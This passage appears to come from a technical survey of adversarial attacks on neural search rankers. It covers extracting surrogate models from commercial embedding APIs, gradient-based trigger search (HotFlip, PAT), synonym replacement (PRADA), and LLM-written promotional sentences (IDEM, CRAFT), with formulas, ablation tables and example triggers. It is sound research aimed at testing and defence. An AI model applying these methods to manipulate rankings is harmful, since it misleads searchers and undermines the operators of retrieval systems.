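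Krishna and colleagues (2020) applied model extraction to BERT. They copied classifiers by sending them random or unrelated text, and the copies performed nearly as well as the originals on tasks such as sentiment classification. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) applied extraction to machine translation. Liu, Kang and colleagues cite both studies as precedents for their own work. They take from the translation study the idea that adversarial text transfers better when the surrogate behaves like the target, and from Krishna and colleagues the finding that starting with a good model produces a better copy.

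Such a surrogate reproduces the target's behaviour but not its parameters. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which extends extraction to language models that judge other models' answers, calls this functionality extraction. Component extraction, by contrast, recovers internal parts such as weights. Functionality extraction is enough for a ranking attack because the attacker can compute gradients from the surrogate.

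Embedding models, which turn text into the vectors that dense retrievers compare, are easier to copy if their operator sells the vectors. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, collected vectors for up to 8.7 million MS MARCO queries and passages from commercial models by OpenAI and Cohere, and trained BERT models to produce vectors pointing in the same direction. Each copy cost less than $300 in total.

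On two sets of TREC queries for MS MARCO, their larger copy of Cohere's model had an average NDCG@10 of 71.8, compared with 71.1 for the original. On 17 other collections, the copy averaged 47.1 and the original 52.8. The copy's average on those collections rose to 51.9 when it encoded only the queries and Cohere's model encoded the passages. The copied query vectors were evidently close enough to the originals to replace them with little loss in ranking quality. Each vector gives the attacker 1,024 numbers from Cohere or 3,072 from OpenAI, whereas a result list gives only an order, so we can't infer from these results how well an attacker with only ranks would do.

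The two groups of researchers disagree about what makes a model easy to copy. Tamber and colleagues found Cohere's model easier to copy than OpenAI's and suspect that it is built on BERT, like their copies. With 100,000 training texts, the copy of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on the TREC queries, while the copy of OpenAI's scored 64.9 even with 400,000. Liu, Kang and colleagues found that surrogates built on BERT-Base matched MiniLM better than they matched BERT-Large, whose architecture is closer to their own. The researchers conclude that, when the training data is unknown, the quality of the target's rankings matters more than a similar architecture. Each comparison involves only two targets, so neither settles the question.

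### Defences against copying

*BESA* (2025), which presents an attack designed to undo defensive changes to outputs, sorts the defences for embedding models into detection, watermarking and perturbation. Little of the research on these defences concerns rankers, and not all of the defences work for systems that return only an ordered list.

Perturbation means changing what the service returns, for example by rounding the vectors or adding noise to them. *Caliber* perturbs scores, and aims to let the operator set in advance how much this degrades the copy. Noise that does not change the order of the results has no effect on a surrogate trained on ranks. To degrade such a surrogate, the operator would have to reorder the results, which also makes them worse for ordinary users.

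Showing fewer results is another option, which can make a copy worse but doesn't prevent one. A list of ten passages yields 45 pairs, plus 40 if the attacker adds four passages that didn't make the list, so the attacker needs almost five times as many queries to collect as many pairs as before. The attacker could also use more passages from outside the list. When Liu, Kang and colleagues used the top 15 and 19 others instead of the top 25 and four others, overlap with MiniLM fell from 77.0 to 76.0 per cent for the surrogate that started with Natural Questions and from 77.0 to 71.4 per cent for the one that started with MS MARCO.

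Query limits also make extraction harder. At 100 queries a day per account, collecting 6,980 rankings takes 70 days with one account, or one day with 70 accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, because each query looks plausible by itself but evidence can accumulate over many of them. *BESA* describes a detection method for embedding models that relies on an attacker's queries covering a much larger part of the embedding space than those of a customer with a specific task. This method could fail for general web search, where ordinary users also search for a wide range of topics.

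Watermarking leaves a trace in a copied model so that the owner of the original can later prove where the copy came from. This helps against a competitor who sells the copy, but an attacker who only uses it as a surrogate to compute triggers can keep it private.

Tamber and colleagues advise operators to start from a model that outsiders can't guess and to avoid publishing details that reveal it. They inferred that Cohere's model was related to BERT partly from its public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Cohere had also published its vectors for the whole MS MARCO collection, which gives an attacker training data without sending queries that a monitor could detect.

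## Finding trigger tokens with gradients

An attacker with a trained surrogate can compute gradients, but still has to use them to choose real tokens. Most published attacks do this with an estimate that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced in *HotFlip* (2017), where they used it to fool a news classifier by changing single characters. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95 per cent confidence.

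### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Let e be the embedding of the current token, and g the gradient of the ranker's score s with respect to e. A small step from e towards the embedding e′ of another token changes the score at the rate (e′ − e) · g, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. If the rate stayed the same all the way to e′, the total change would be

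s(e′) − s(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote this with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the current character and a 0 for every other. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from a's position to b's, so the estimate is the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a. The embedding version comes from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). An attacker who minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a score looks for the most negative value.

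Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with g = (2, −1) and e = (0, 0). A candidate token at (1, 0.5) has an estimated gain of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. A candidate at (0.2, −1) has an estimated gain of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. A candidate at (−1, 0) has an estimated gain of −2, so it would lower the score.

The attacker runs the model forwards once to get the score and backwards once to get the gradient at every position. Dot products between these gradients and the embedding table then estimate how much substituting each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens at each position would change the score. Computing the exact score for every one-token replacement in a six-token trigger would take about 6 × 30,000 = 180,000 runs of the model.

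### Rescoring the best candidates

The score rarely keeps changing at its initial rate over the whole distance between two tokens. Suppose the real score in the example is s(x, y) = 2x − y − 1.5x². Its gradient at (0, 0) is still (2, −1), so the three estimates stay the same, but the real gain is 0 for the first candidate and 1.34 for the second. An attacker who relied on the estimates would pick the first and gain nothing. The estimate also grows without limit the further a candidate lies in the direction of the gradient, although it becomes less reliable with distance.

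Attackers therefore use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then rescore each token on it by running the model. Wallace and colleagues used shortlists of, for example, 20 tokens per position, and report that rescoring greatly improved their results. When Liu, Kang and colleagues used HotFlip as a baseline for their own attack, they rescored the best 50 tokens at each of six positions, which takes 300 runs per round. Rescoring can't recover a good token if the estimate ranked it too low for the shortlist.

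Tokens also affect one another, so one replacement makes the gradients at all the other positions out of date. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradients after each change. They also use beam search, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at every step, because the best first replacement may not be part of the best pair. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search made a large difference against question-answering models and almost none against classifiers. Attacks on language-model rerankers, such as the one in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), now use the same combination of a gradient shortlist and exact scoring.

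### One query or all of them

*White-to-Black* (2019) points out that nothing HotFlip finds for one text helps with the next. Wallace and colleagues looked instead for universal triggers, token sequences that work on any input. They average the gradient over a batch of texts, so that each replacement lowers the loss for the whole batch. When they put "zoning tapping fiennes", a trigger computed on other reviews, in front of positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent.

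Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, tried both approaches on ranking. They fine-tuned BERT-Base on MS MARCO passages and on ClueWeb09, a collection of much longer web documents, and attacked the resulting rankers with full access to their parameters. For each query they ranked 100 candidates, then drew ten at random from the lower half to promote and ten from the upper half to demote. The attack puts placeholder tokens at the start of the text, then uses the HotFlip estimate and beam search to replace them until the score stops improving.

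On MS MARCO, three tokens chosen for the query moved passages from below 50th place into the top three on average. Three tokens also pushed passages from the top 50 down to between 94th and 100th place. On ClueWeb09, Wang and colleagues added five tokens and report a shift of about 80, which must be a percentage of the largest possible move, because documents in the lower half can rise by only 74.5 places on average. The shift was 46 per cent with one token, above 90 per cent with seven and close to the maximum with 20.

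The promotion result is less dramatic than it sounds. Wang and colleagues call the lower half "non-relevant" because of its rank alone, so many of these passages may be on the right topic and need only a small increase in score. About half of the promoting tokens were words from the query, so the attack is partly query insertion. The only control was random tokens, so we can't tell how much the gradient search improves on copying three words of the query.

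The attack was weaker when all queries had to share the same tokens, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the compromise between queries. Promoting a passage may also be difficult for another reason. When Wallace and colleagues attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, their triggers could hardly ever make a model answer "yes". They suspect that the models rely on words that the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger can't supply those for every pair. Similarly, a fixed trigger in ranking can't contain the words of queries that the attacker has never seen. Wang and colleagues also optimised the shared tokens over their whole set of queries and don't report a separate test set, so the tokens could do worse on new queries.

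Some tokens recurred even though they were chosen separately for each query. "Acceptable" lowered the rank of ClueWeb09 documents for many unrelated queries, while "tornadoes" and "hurricane" were often among the tokens that raised a document's rank. Wang and colleagues then added the five most frequent demoting tokens to all the top-ranked documents, which fell by 83 places on average, compared with 79 for the tokens optimised over all queries. The optimisation had therefore not found the most effective shared tokens.

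### Soft words and semantic collisions

HotFlip changes one real token at a time. Song and colleagues use a search that adjusts all positions together to produce semantic collisions, which are unrelated texts that a model judges similar to a query. Each position has a list z with one number for every word in the vocabulary. The function softmax(z/τ) turns these numbers into probabilities, which define a soft word at that position, a weighted mix of vocabulary words. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the probabilities are, and when it is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on one word. Because z can change gradually, the attacker can follow the gradient.

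The attacker then has to convert the soft words into real ones. Song and colleagues do this from left to right with a beam search, because taking the most probable word at each position ignores the neighbouring words and works poorly. At each position they try the most probable words and score the whole text, with real words on the left and soft words still on the right. If the score can still improve, they turn the chosen words back into soft words and repeat the process.

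Song and colleagues compared this method with HotFlip on the irrelevant newspaper articles described earlier. HotFlip moved none of the articles into the top ten and 16.5 per cent into the top 100, while the collisions moved almost half into the top ten and 86.7 per cent into the top 100. The collisions were 30 tokens long, ten times as long as the triggers that Wang and colleagues used on MS MARCO. Song and colleagues had excluded the query's own words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the query, so the attack had to find less obvious words.

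For collisions that read more naturally, they let a language model propose each next word and use the gradient to shift its proposals towards words that raise the similarity. The beam search then maximises

(1 − β) × similarity + β × log P

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the text, and β sets how much fluency counts. These collisions had 35 tokens. The share of articles in the top ten dropped to a quarter of what it had been, although 60.6 per cent still reached the top 100.

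### How PAT builds a trigger

Liu, Kang and colleagues adapted this procedure to passages and surrogates. They call their method Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger generation, or PAT. The anchor is a text made of the three highest-ranked passages for the query, and the aim is to make the surrogate prefer the target passage to it. PAT builds the trigger from left to right:

1. A language model computes a number for every word that could come next. PAT raises the numbers of certain favoured words, which are the words in the anchor and the 200 words that the surrogate rates as most similar to the query.
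2. Softmax turns the numbers into a soft word. A few gradient steps adjust it to reduce the surrogate's pairwise loss, with the trigger as the better text and the anchor as the worse.
3. PAT takes the most probable real words and calculates a combined score for each.
4. Beam search keeps the ten best partial triggers and moves to the next position, until the trigger is six tokens long.

The combined score for a candidate word w is

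s(q, t + w) + λ₁ log P(t + w) + λ₂ N(p, t + w)

Here t is the trigger so far, s is the surrogate's relevance score for the query q, and P is the language model's probability. N is the probability, as estimated by BERT's next-sentence model, that the trigger continues the target passage p. Liu, Kang and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.1 and λ₂ to 0.8. The two weights aren't comparable, because N lies between 0 and 1 whereas a log probability can be a large negative number.

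PAT thus favours the kind of word that Song and colleagues prohibited. This probably helps it work with only six tokens, but it also makes the method more like query insertion.

The anchor has less influence on the trigger than the method's name suggests. With u as the surrogate's score difference from the previous section, the loss is log(1 + e^(−(u_t − u_A))), where u_t belongs to the trigger and u_A to the anchor. The anchor's text never changes, so its score enters the gradient only as part of a positive factor, 1 / (1 + e^(u_t − u_A)). This factor changes the gradient's size but not its direction, so the gradient points the same way as it would if the attacker only tried to raise the trigger's score. The anchor can influence the choice of words more directly through the list of favoured words. Liu, Kang and colleagues don't test the method without an anchor, or without the favoured words.

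The published algorithm also differs from the stated objective. The objective compares the anchor with the trigger and the passage together, but in the algorithm the surrogate scores the trigger alone, and the passage appears only in the next-sentence term. Without that term, the search would not depend on the passage, so five passages attacked for the same query could all get the same trigger, apart from random variation.

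### What each term costs

Liu, Kang and colleagues measured the tradeoff by removing the terms one at a time. The table shows white-box results, meaning that they both computed and tested the triggers on the surrogates. They used five passages for each of 100 queries, so one passage corresponds to 0.2 percentage points.

| Method | MiniLM surrogate: top 20 (%) | Top 100 (%) | Average gain | BERT-Large surrogate: top 100 (%) | Average gain |
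|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query insertion | 79.0 | 93.8 | 958.0 | 98.5 | 984.9 |
| HotFlip | 0.0 | 0.6 | 150.9 | 0.5 | 173.3 |
| PAT with all terms | 9.4 | 25.8 | 485.7 | 22.0 | 471.5 |
| PAT with greedy search | 7.2 | 15.2 | 329.3 | 25.6 | 457.8 |
| PAT without fluency | 13.6 | 34.2 | 603.6 | 26.8 | 530.6 |
| PAT without next-sentence fit | 17.6 | 41.2 | 680.3 | 28.8 | 601.4 |
| PAT without either | 22.4 | 39.6 | 651.1 | 30.0 | 605.6 |

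Requiring next-sentence fit limits the attack more than requiring fluency. Dropping next-sentence fit brought another 15.4 per cent of passages into the top 100 on the MiniLM surrogate and another 6.8 per cent on the other, while dropping fluency brought in another 8.4 and 4.8 per cent. These gains aren't additive. On the MiniLM surrogate, removing both terms put slightly fewer passages in the top 100 than removing next-sentence fit alone, but more in the top 20. Triggers built with both terms raise passages less but are harder to notice. Annotators judged 70 per cent of a sample of passages altered with these triggers to be normal, and no more than 14 per cent when either term was missing.

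Beam search helped on one surrogate but made little difference on the other, where greedy search, which keeps only the best partial trigger, put more passages in the top 100. Beam search finds triggers with a better combined score, but part of that score measures naturalness, so a trigger can score better without improving the passage's rank. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* describes a similar problem with fixed weights, which tend to favour one goal too much. Its attack adjusts the weights at each step, giving more weight to readability when the model is confident about the next token and to ranking when it is uncertain.

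The first two rows matter most to a tester. The unconstrained searches could use the query's words, yet none came close to query insertion. The query is sometimes longer than six tokens, but this can't explain a difference between 93.8 and 39.6 per cent, let alone 0.6. The searches evidently missed much better triggers. The HotFlip baseline looks especially weak beside the results of Wang and colleagues, who used the same estimate with fewer tokens, although their passages had far fewer places to climb. Liu, Kang and colleagues started from six copies of "the" and changed one token at a time, so their search may have got stuck early. A gradient attack may therefore fail because the search is poor, and the ranker may be no more robust than before.

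These figures also come from the models used to compute the triggers. On MiniLM itself, the full triggers brought 15.2 per cent of passages into the top 100.

### The volcano query again

For the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", Liu, Kang and colleagues print the trigger that each version of PAT produced for the passage about the French and Indian War. The passage started in 998th place. The ranks are those MiniLM-L-12 assigned after the trigger was inserted.

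| Version | Trigger | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Without either constraint | this type known protovolf | 14 |
| Without fluency | type known as torvolf | 6 |
| Without next-sentence fit | this type occurs two convolf | 123 |
| With both constraints | is known as torvolf | 65 |

All the invented words, including "torvolf", end in "volf", the last four letters of "pavolf", the rarest word in the query. BERT's tokenizer splits words it doesn't know into fragments, so the search probably picked the final fragments of "pavolf" and put them after a different beginning. This would also explain why triggers of six tokens contain only four or five words. A filter for the exact word "pavolf" would not find any of the invented words.

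With both constraints, the trigger lost the query word "type" and the passage ranked 51 places lower than without them. The word alone can't explain the difference, because the trigger that reached only 123rd place also contains it. Removing only the fluency constraint gave a better rank than removing both, although the search was less restricted without either. One example can't separate the effects of the constraints from chance in a particular search. Liu, Kang and colleagues write that the passage can become the top candidate after the insertion, but the best rank they show is sixth.

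### Where the trigger goes

Wang and colleagues compared changes at six positions in ClueWeb09 documents: the start, the middle, the end, random places, and where the original tokens had the largest and the smallest gradients. Changes at the start moved documents much further than changes anywhere else, even where the gradients were largest. Karmakar and colleagues also use gradients to choose the position in one version of their one-word attack, but they fix the word in advance.

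Liu, Kang and colleagues inserted triggers at three positions and tested them on MiniLM. The PAT figures are the percentages of passages that reached the top 100.

| Method | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT with all terms | 15.2 | 9.6 | 17.2 |
| PAT without next-sentence fit | 29.4 | 19.8 | 18.4 |
| PAT without either constraint | 33.4 | 26.6 | 24.0 |

Query insertion also worked best at the front, with 81.8 per cent compared with 61.8 per cent at the end. These are probably top-50 rates, because the paper elsewhere gives 81.8 per cent as the top-50 rate and 89.8 per cent as the top-100 rate.

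The full version of PAT is the exception, doing slightly better with triggers at the end than at the front. The difference is only about ten passages, but the method's design may explain it. The next-sentence term rewards triggers that could follow the passage, yet Liu, Kang and colleagues normally put them before it. Including this term lowered the result by 14.2 percentage points at the front, but by only 1.2 at the end, where the trigger does follow the passage. Testing triggers only at the front could therefore exaggerate how much rank an attacker loses by making them fit naturally.

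### Why rankers respond to these tokens

Research on the inner workings of cross-encoders suggests an explanation for trigger words that copy or nearly copy words in the query. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traced how one such model computes its score and found a method close to BM25, but with matching by meaning. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, measure how well the passage's words match each query word, including approximate matches. The embedding table contains information about how rare each word is, and later heads appear to add up the matches, giving rare words more weight. In such a model, "torvolf" could count as a good match for the query word with the most weight. However, the study didn't examine triggers, and nobody seems to have traced this example through MiniLM.

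Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the effect of position: BERT rankers may have learned to treat words at the start of a document as more important. They leave the question open.

Tokens that work for many unrelated queries are harder to explain. In the sentence-pair task of Wallace and colleagues, such tokens worked largely because of patterns in the training data. The word "nobody" occurs so often in the examples labelled as contradictions that the models learned to rely on it. Putting it in front of the second sentence made one model classify 99.43 per cent of valid inferences as contradictions. When Wallace and colleagues instead chose the words most strongly associated with that label, without using gradients, these worked almost as well. Word associations explained much less of the triggers' success against question-answering models.

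They don't seem to explain the ranking tokens either. Wang and colleagues found that the recurring words were neither frequent in the collection nor strongly associated with the relevance labels. Many of the promoting words were related to nature, religion, ethnicity or medicine, and these topics appeared with both datasets. Both rankers started from the same pre-trained BERT, so the preference may come from pre-training. The datasets could also be responsible, as medical words were more prominent with MS MARCO and words about religion and nature with ClueWeb09. However, Wang and colleagues counted only eight queries on nature among the 200 in ClueWeb09, compared with about 24 on diseases and 14 on ethnicity, and eight seems too few to explain why "tornadoes" recurred so often. Fine-tuning a different pre-trained model on the same data would help separate the two explanations. If "tornadoes"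 still promoted documents for unrelated queries, BERT's pre-training could not be the only cause.

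## Rewriting words and adding sentences

A trigger such as "is known as torvolf" makes no sense to a reader. Attacks that replace words with synonyms or add whole sentences produce more natural text. They also tend to rely less on gradients and more on trying edits and checking how the ranking changes, so an attacker may need to have many more edited texts ranked than if they computed a trigger on a surrogate.

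### PRADA in four stages

PRADA starts with the surrogate that Wu and colleagues train on the target's top results. Its loss adds up the hinge losses between the target document d and every other document d′ in the list:

L = Σ max(0, 1 − s(q, d) + s(q, d′))

In the second stage, PRADA calculates the gradient of the loss L with respect to each token's embedding and ranks the tokens by the squared length of that gradient. A long gradient means that a small change to the embedding would change the loss a lot, but there may be no real word that would improve the rank. PRADA selects the top 50 tokens in a document, or the top 20 in a passage.

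The competitors don't affect this selection, for the same reason that PAT's anchor doesn't affect the direction of its gradient. PRADA would select the same words if its only objective were to raise the surrogate's score.

The third stage moves the embeddings of the selected tokens against the gradient in three steps. Image attacks normally cap the total movement to keep the change invisible, but Wu and colleagues removed the cap because keeping it led to poor results. The perturbed vectors don't have to match any word, because PRADA uses them only to choose between synonyms.

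In the fourth stage, PRADA looks up synonyms for each selected word in a separate embedding space, built so that only synonyms lie close together. It considers those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word and picks the one whose BERT embedding is closest to the perturbed vector. It then submits the document with this synonym to the target for ranking. PRADA keeps the synonym if the rank improves and otherwise restores the original word, so the document never ends up lower than it started.

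The published pseudocode differs from this description in comparing the synonyms with the original word's vector instead of the perturbed one, which would make the third stage pointless. This is probably a misprint, since the vectors it compares belong to different embedding spaces.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a document about Japan's government rose from 60th to 35th place for the query "government does do". PRADA replaced "today" with "currently" and "useful" with "helpful", but it also produced "constitution monarchy" and "did japan has". PRADA evidently counts different forms of a word as synonyms, so it can break the grammar without changing the topic.

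PRADA succeeded on 96.7 per cent of 1,800 documents, changing 4.0 per cent of the words, and on 91.4 per cent of 1,800 passages, changing 7.8 per cent. In the control attacks, replacing 50 words changed 13.0 per cent of a document, and replacing 20 changed 24.5 per cent of a passage. At those rates, PRADA changed about 15 words per document and six per passage, so fewer than a third of the selected tokens led to a replacement.

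An attack counts as a success here if it raises a text by at least one place. When Bigdeli and colleagues reran PRADA on passages ranked 51st to 100th, only 1.2 per cent reached the top ten. In the original experiments, overwriting part of the text with repeated query words, without any rank checks, succeeded on 93.1 per cent of documents and 99.5 per cent of passages. Wu and colleagues suggest that short passages contain too few important words for PRADA to choose from, whereas the repeated query words make up about 24 per cent of an overwritten passage.

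### Gradients compared with feedback

Wu and colleagues also tested versions of PRADA with parts removed or replaced by random choices. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Version of PRADA | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Random words instead of those with the longest gradients | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| Random perturbation instead of gradient steps | 94.7 | 90.2 |
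| Words nearest to the perturbed vectors instead of checked synonyms | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| Random perturbation and nearest words | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Complete, with the target's own gradients | 96.8 | 94.4 |

The gradient's direction hardly matters when the rank checks are in place. Wu and colleagues found that replacing it with a random direction reduced the attack's performance by 2.0 percentage points on documents and 1.2 on passages, and neither drop was statistically significant. The gradient's length was more useful, since choosing words at random instead reduced performance by 10.6 points on documents and 4.3 on passages.

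Without the checked synonyms, the direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. Random perturbation succeeded on 5.8 per cent of documents and gradient steps on 39.6 per cent, with a similar difference on passages. The surrogate's gradients therefore contain information about the target, but an attacker who can test every synonym on the target barely needs it. If each synonym had an independent one-in-fifteen chance of improving the rank, at least one of 50 would improve it 97 per cent of the time.

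When Wu and colleagues used the target as its own surrogate, which gave the attack perfect gradients, the success rate rose by only 0.1 points on documents and 3.0 on passages. The benefit was clearer in the share of words changed on passages, which rose from 7.8 to 10.2 per cent because more of the proposed synonyms passed the check. With random perturbation the share was also 7.8 per cent, which suggests that the original surrogate's gradient direction was no better than chance at picking synonyms that the target would reward.

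This version lacks both the rank check and the restriction to synonyms, so the drop to 39.6 per cent doesn't measure the value of feedback alone. A version that kept the synonyms but omitted the rank check would separate the two effects, but Wu and colleagues don't report one. They say the version they tested replaces all the selected words, yet it changed only 4.5 per cent of each document, perhaps because the nearest word was often the original one.

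Another missing control is pure trial and error, which would replace random words with random synonyms and use the same number of rank checks. Randomising only the choice of words still gave 86 to 87 per cent, so this control could do nearly as well as the full attack. A tester who runs PRADA should include it.

The rank checks also make PRADA's results on other rankers harder to interpret. With a BERT surrogate, it succeeded on 96.1 per cent of documents against Conv-KNRM and 95.7 per cent against Duet, two older rankers with quite different designs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the edits transfer between models, but acknowledge that querying the target also plays an important role. The ablation makes the querying explanation more likely.

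### Adding a sentence

IDEM, the attack in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023), adds a sentence that connects the document to the query and leaves the original text unchanged. It uses BART, a language model pre-trained to fill gaps in text. The attacker gives BART the query, the words "It is known that", a blank and then the document. Because BART uses the text on both sides of the blank, the sentence it generates tends to relate to both the query and the document.

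BART isn't trained to raise a document's rank, so IDEM generates many sentences, up to 500 per document according to Bigdeli and colleagues, and selects one afterwards. It tries each sentence at every position between the document's own sentences and keeps the version with the best balance of fluency and relevance. With 500 sentences and five positions, there are 2,500 versions, and an attacker who scores them on the target needs one query for each.

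EMPRA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers as CRAFT, uses sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. It moves through the embedding space in small steps from the document's content towards the query and generates sentences from the vectors along the way. Bigdeli and colleagues say it does not depend on any surrogate. In their tests on mid-ranked passages, EMPRA added about 30 tokens on average and IDEM about 12, a substantial difference in such short texts.

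In their example for the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", the original passage ranks 72nd and explains which tax form members of the clergy may need for their expenses. IDEM added "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return", which is grammatical but circular, and the passage rose to 60th. EMPRA added text that mentions a tax form and then breaks off with "Learn how to do U.S.", and the passage rose to 25th.

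RL-MARA, from 2024, combines changes to words, phrases and sentences. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to a reward. Each edit is one action in a sequence, and a surrogate ranker guides the choices. An attack of this kind could replace a word where that is enough and otherwise add a sentence. It takes more work, because the attacker has to train both the surrogate and the program that chooses the edits. Bigdeli and colleagues left RL-MARA out of their comparison because its code isn't public and they found the published description too incomplete to reproduce the attack.

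### Revising a passage from its rank

A large language model can also revise a text repeatedly in response to its rank. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses documents ranked above the target document as anchors. For each anchor, the attack sets how many words the language model may change, prompts the model to make the edits, and checks the results before the next step. The anchors presumably give the model examples of text that the ranker scores highly, and the nearer ones are easier to outrank than the first result.

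This method requires no surrogate or gradients, but the attacker needs new rankings from the target for every text they attack. Bigdeli and colleagues ran it with five steps and found that it also changes much of the original text. On mid-ranked passages it inserted 22 tokens on average, while the edit distance was 39, so it must have deleted or replaced about 16 others. They warn that rewriting on this scale can alter the message that the attacker wanted people to read. For instance, a page meant to promote a particular claim about a product may no longer make that claim.

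### Training a model on successful sentences

In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues introduce CRAFT, a method that uses the target's responses to train a language model in advance. They first had an existing model, Qwen3-32B, write sentences for 10,000 passages, ten for each of 1,000 queries. They gave the model the query, the passage and the five highest-ranked passages. Each sentence had to include at least five key terms from the query and those top results, or words close to them in meaning, and could not contain or answer the query.

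The researchers inserted every sentence at every possible position and had the target rank each version. If none reached the top ten, they gave the language model its best attempts and had it try again, for up to five rounds. The best version reached the top ten for 62.2 per cent of passages that started between 51st and 100th place, and 29.1 per cent of those that started at the very bottom. For about 63 per cent of the mid-ranked passages, the best position for the added sentence was the beginning of the passage.

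Bigdeli and colleagues kept only sentences that had moved a mid-ranked passage into the top ten or a bottom-ranked one into the top 50, which left 5,580 training examples. They fine-tuned two other language models on these to produce the successful sentence from the query, the passage and the top results.

The last stage is preference training. The fine-tuned model writes several sentences for the same passage, and the target ranks the results. The preferred sentence, s⁺, is the best of those that reach the top ten, and the rejected sentence, s⁻, is the best of those that don't. With π as the probability that the model gives to a sentence, the loss is

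L = −log σ(β [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred sentence becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It has the same form as the loss that Liu, Kang and colleagues used to train their surrogate, with a language model's log probabilities in place of a ranker's scores. A pair can consist of sentences that led to 10th and 11th place, so some preferences probably reflect very small differences in score.

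Preference training raised the share of mid-ranked MS MARCO passages that reached the top ten from 25.6 to 44.5 per cent with the stronger model, and the share of bottom-ranked passages from 9.2 to 22.2 per cent. The weaker model moved 37 per cent of mid-ranked passages into the top ten when it was trained on all the examples, but only 11 per cent when it was trained on 40 per cent of them.

The trained model also learned more than a list of sentences that had worked before. It succeeded on 445 of 1,000 test passages (44.5 per cent), but only 375 of the 1,000 belonged to queries for which the original search had found a sentence good enough for training. At least 70 of the successes therefore came from queries for which that search had found none.

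CRAFT requires far more rankings from the target than attacks that need a surrogate, though Bigdeli and colleagues present it as an advance on those attacks. They don't report the total, but if the first model wrote five sentences per round and each passage had four places to insert them, one round would take 200,000 rankings and five rounds up to a million. Preference training and the final choice among finished sentences add more. Liu, Kang and colleagues trained their surrogate with 6,980 rankings, all of unedited passages.

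An outsider has to publish each version before testing it, so they couldn't make hundreds of thousands of attempts. They could instead train CRAFT on a public ranker and hope the sentences also work on the target. The public ranker would then be a surrogate, even though the attacker never calculates a gradient on it.

### When an edit makes a passage relevant

A ranker should move a passage up when an edit makes it more useful to the person searching. In one of Bigdeli and colleagues' tests, the query is which county Toledo, Ohio, is in, and the passage describes the nearby city of Port Clinton. If its author added that Toledo is in Lucas County, the passage would answer the query and should rank higher, whatever the author's motive.

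CRAFT's rule against answering the query should exclude such cases, but the published examples show that it doesn't always. For "what is oxycodone", the passage is a personal account of withdrawal symptoms, and the added sentence begins by describing oxycodone as a prescribed opioid, which answers the query. Bigdeli and colleagues list this as a failed attack because the passage didn't rise far enough in the ranking. From the user's point of view, though, the ranker may have undervalued a passage that had become more relevant.

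The income tax passage is a clearer case of manipulation. CRAFT added an opening sentence about how "filling out income tax returns involves carefully reviewing each section for accuracy". The passage rose from 72nd to fourth place, although the addition gives no new information about how to fill out a return. The sentence also repeats most of the query with slightly different word forms, so it complies with the ban on including the query but is still close to query insertion.

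Failed attacks suggest that the ranking does depend partly on whether the added sentence fits the passage. Bigdeli and colleagues used a language model to sort 200 failures by their most likely cause. Of the 100 failures involving passages that started at the bottom, 67 were attributed to a mismatch in topic. In one of them, a sentence about the length of a day on Venus was added to a passage about waiting times for disability hearings. Among the mid-ranked passages, the most common attributed cause, with 40 cases, was that the sentence repeated what the passage already contained. The researchers didn't test these explanations by changing the sentences and ranking the passages again.

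Replacing a word with a true synonym adds no information, so if the passage's rank changes, the ranker has treated two equally relevant texts differently. This makes synonym replacement a cleaner test of consistency than adding a sentence, as long as the replacements really are synonyms. But it doesn't show intent either, since an honest author might also change "physician" to "doctor" because readers search for that word.

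Semantic similarity scores can't distinguish manipulation from improvement, because they compare the edited text only with the original, not with the query. A useful answer and an empty sentence of the same length can lower the score by the same amount. In Bigdeli and colleagues' tests on mid-ranked MS MARCO passages, every method except Attack-in-the-Chain produced text with a similarity of 0.9, while the share of passages that reached the top ten ranged from 1.2 to 44.5 per cent.

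A high similarity score doesn't show that the original meaning has survived. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rate, from 0 to 2, how well edited documents preserved the original meaning. Documents overwritten with repeated query words averaged 0.43, despite a similarity of 0.88. PRADA's documents averaged 1.37, with a similarity of 0.95. The annotators often disagreed, especially about the overwritten documents, but the difference between the two averages is large.

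A minimum similarity threshold can also reject an improvement to a passage while accepting a manipulation. Adding a correct answer that the passage lacked may change its vector more than restating its topic in the words of the query.

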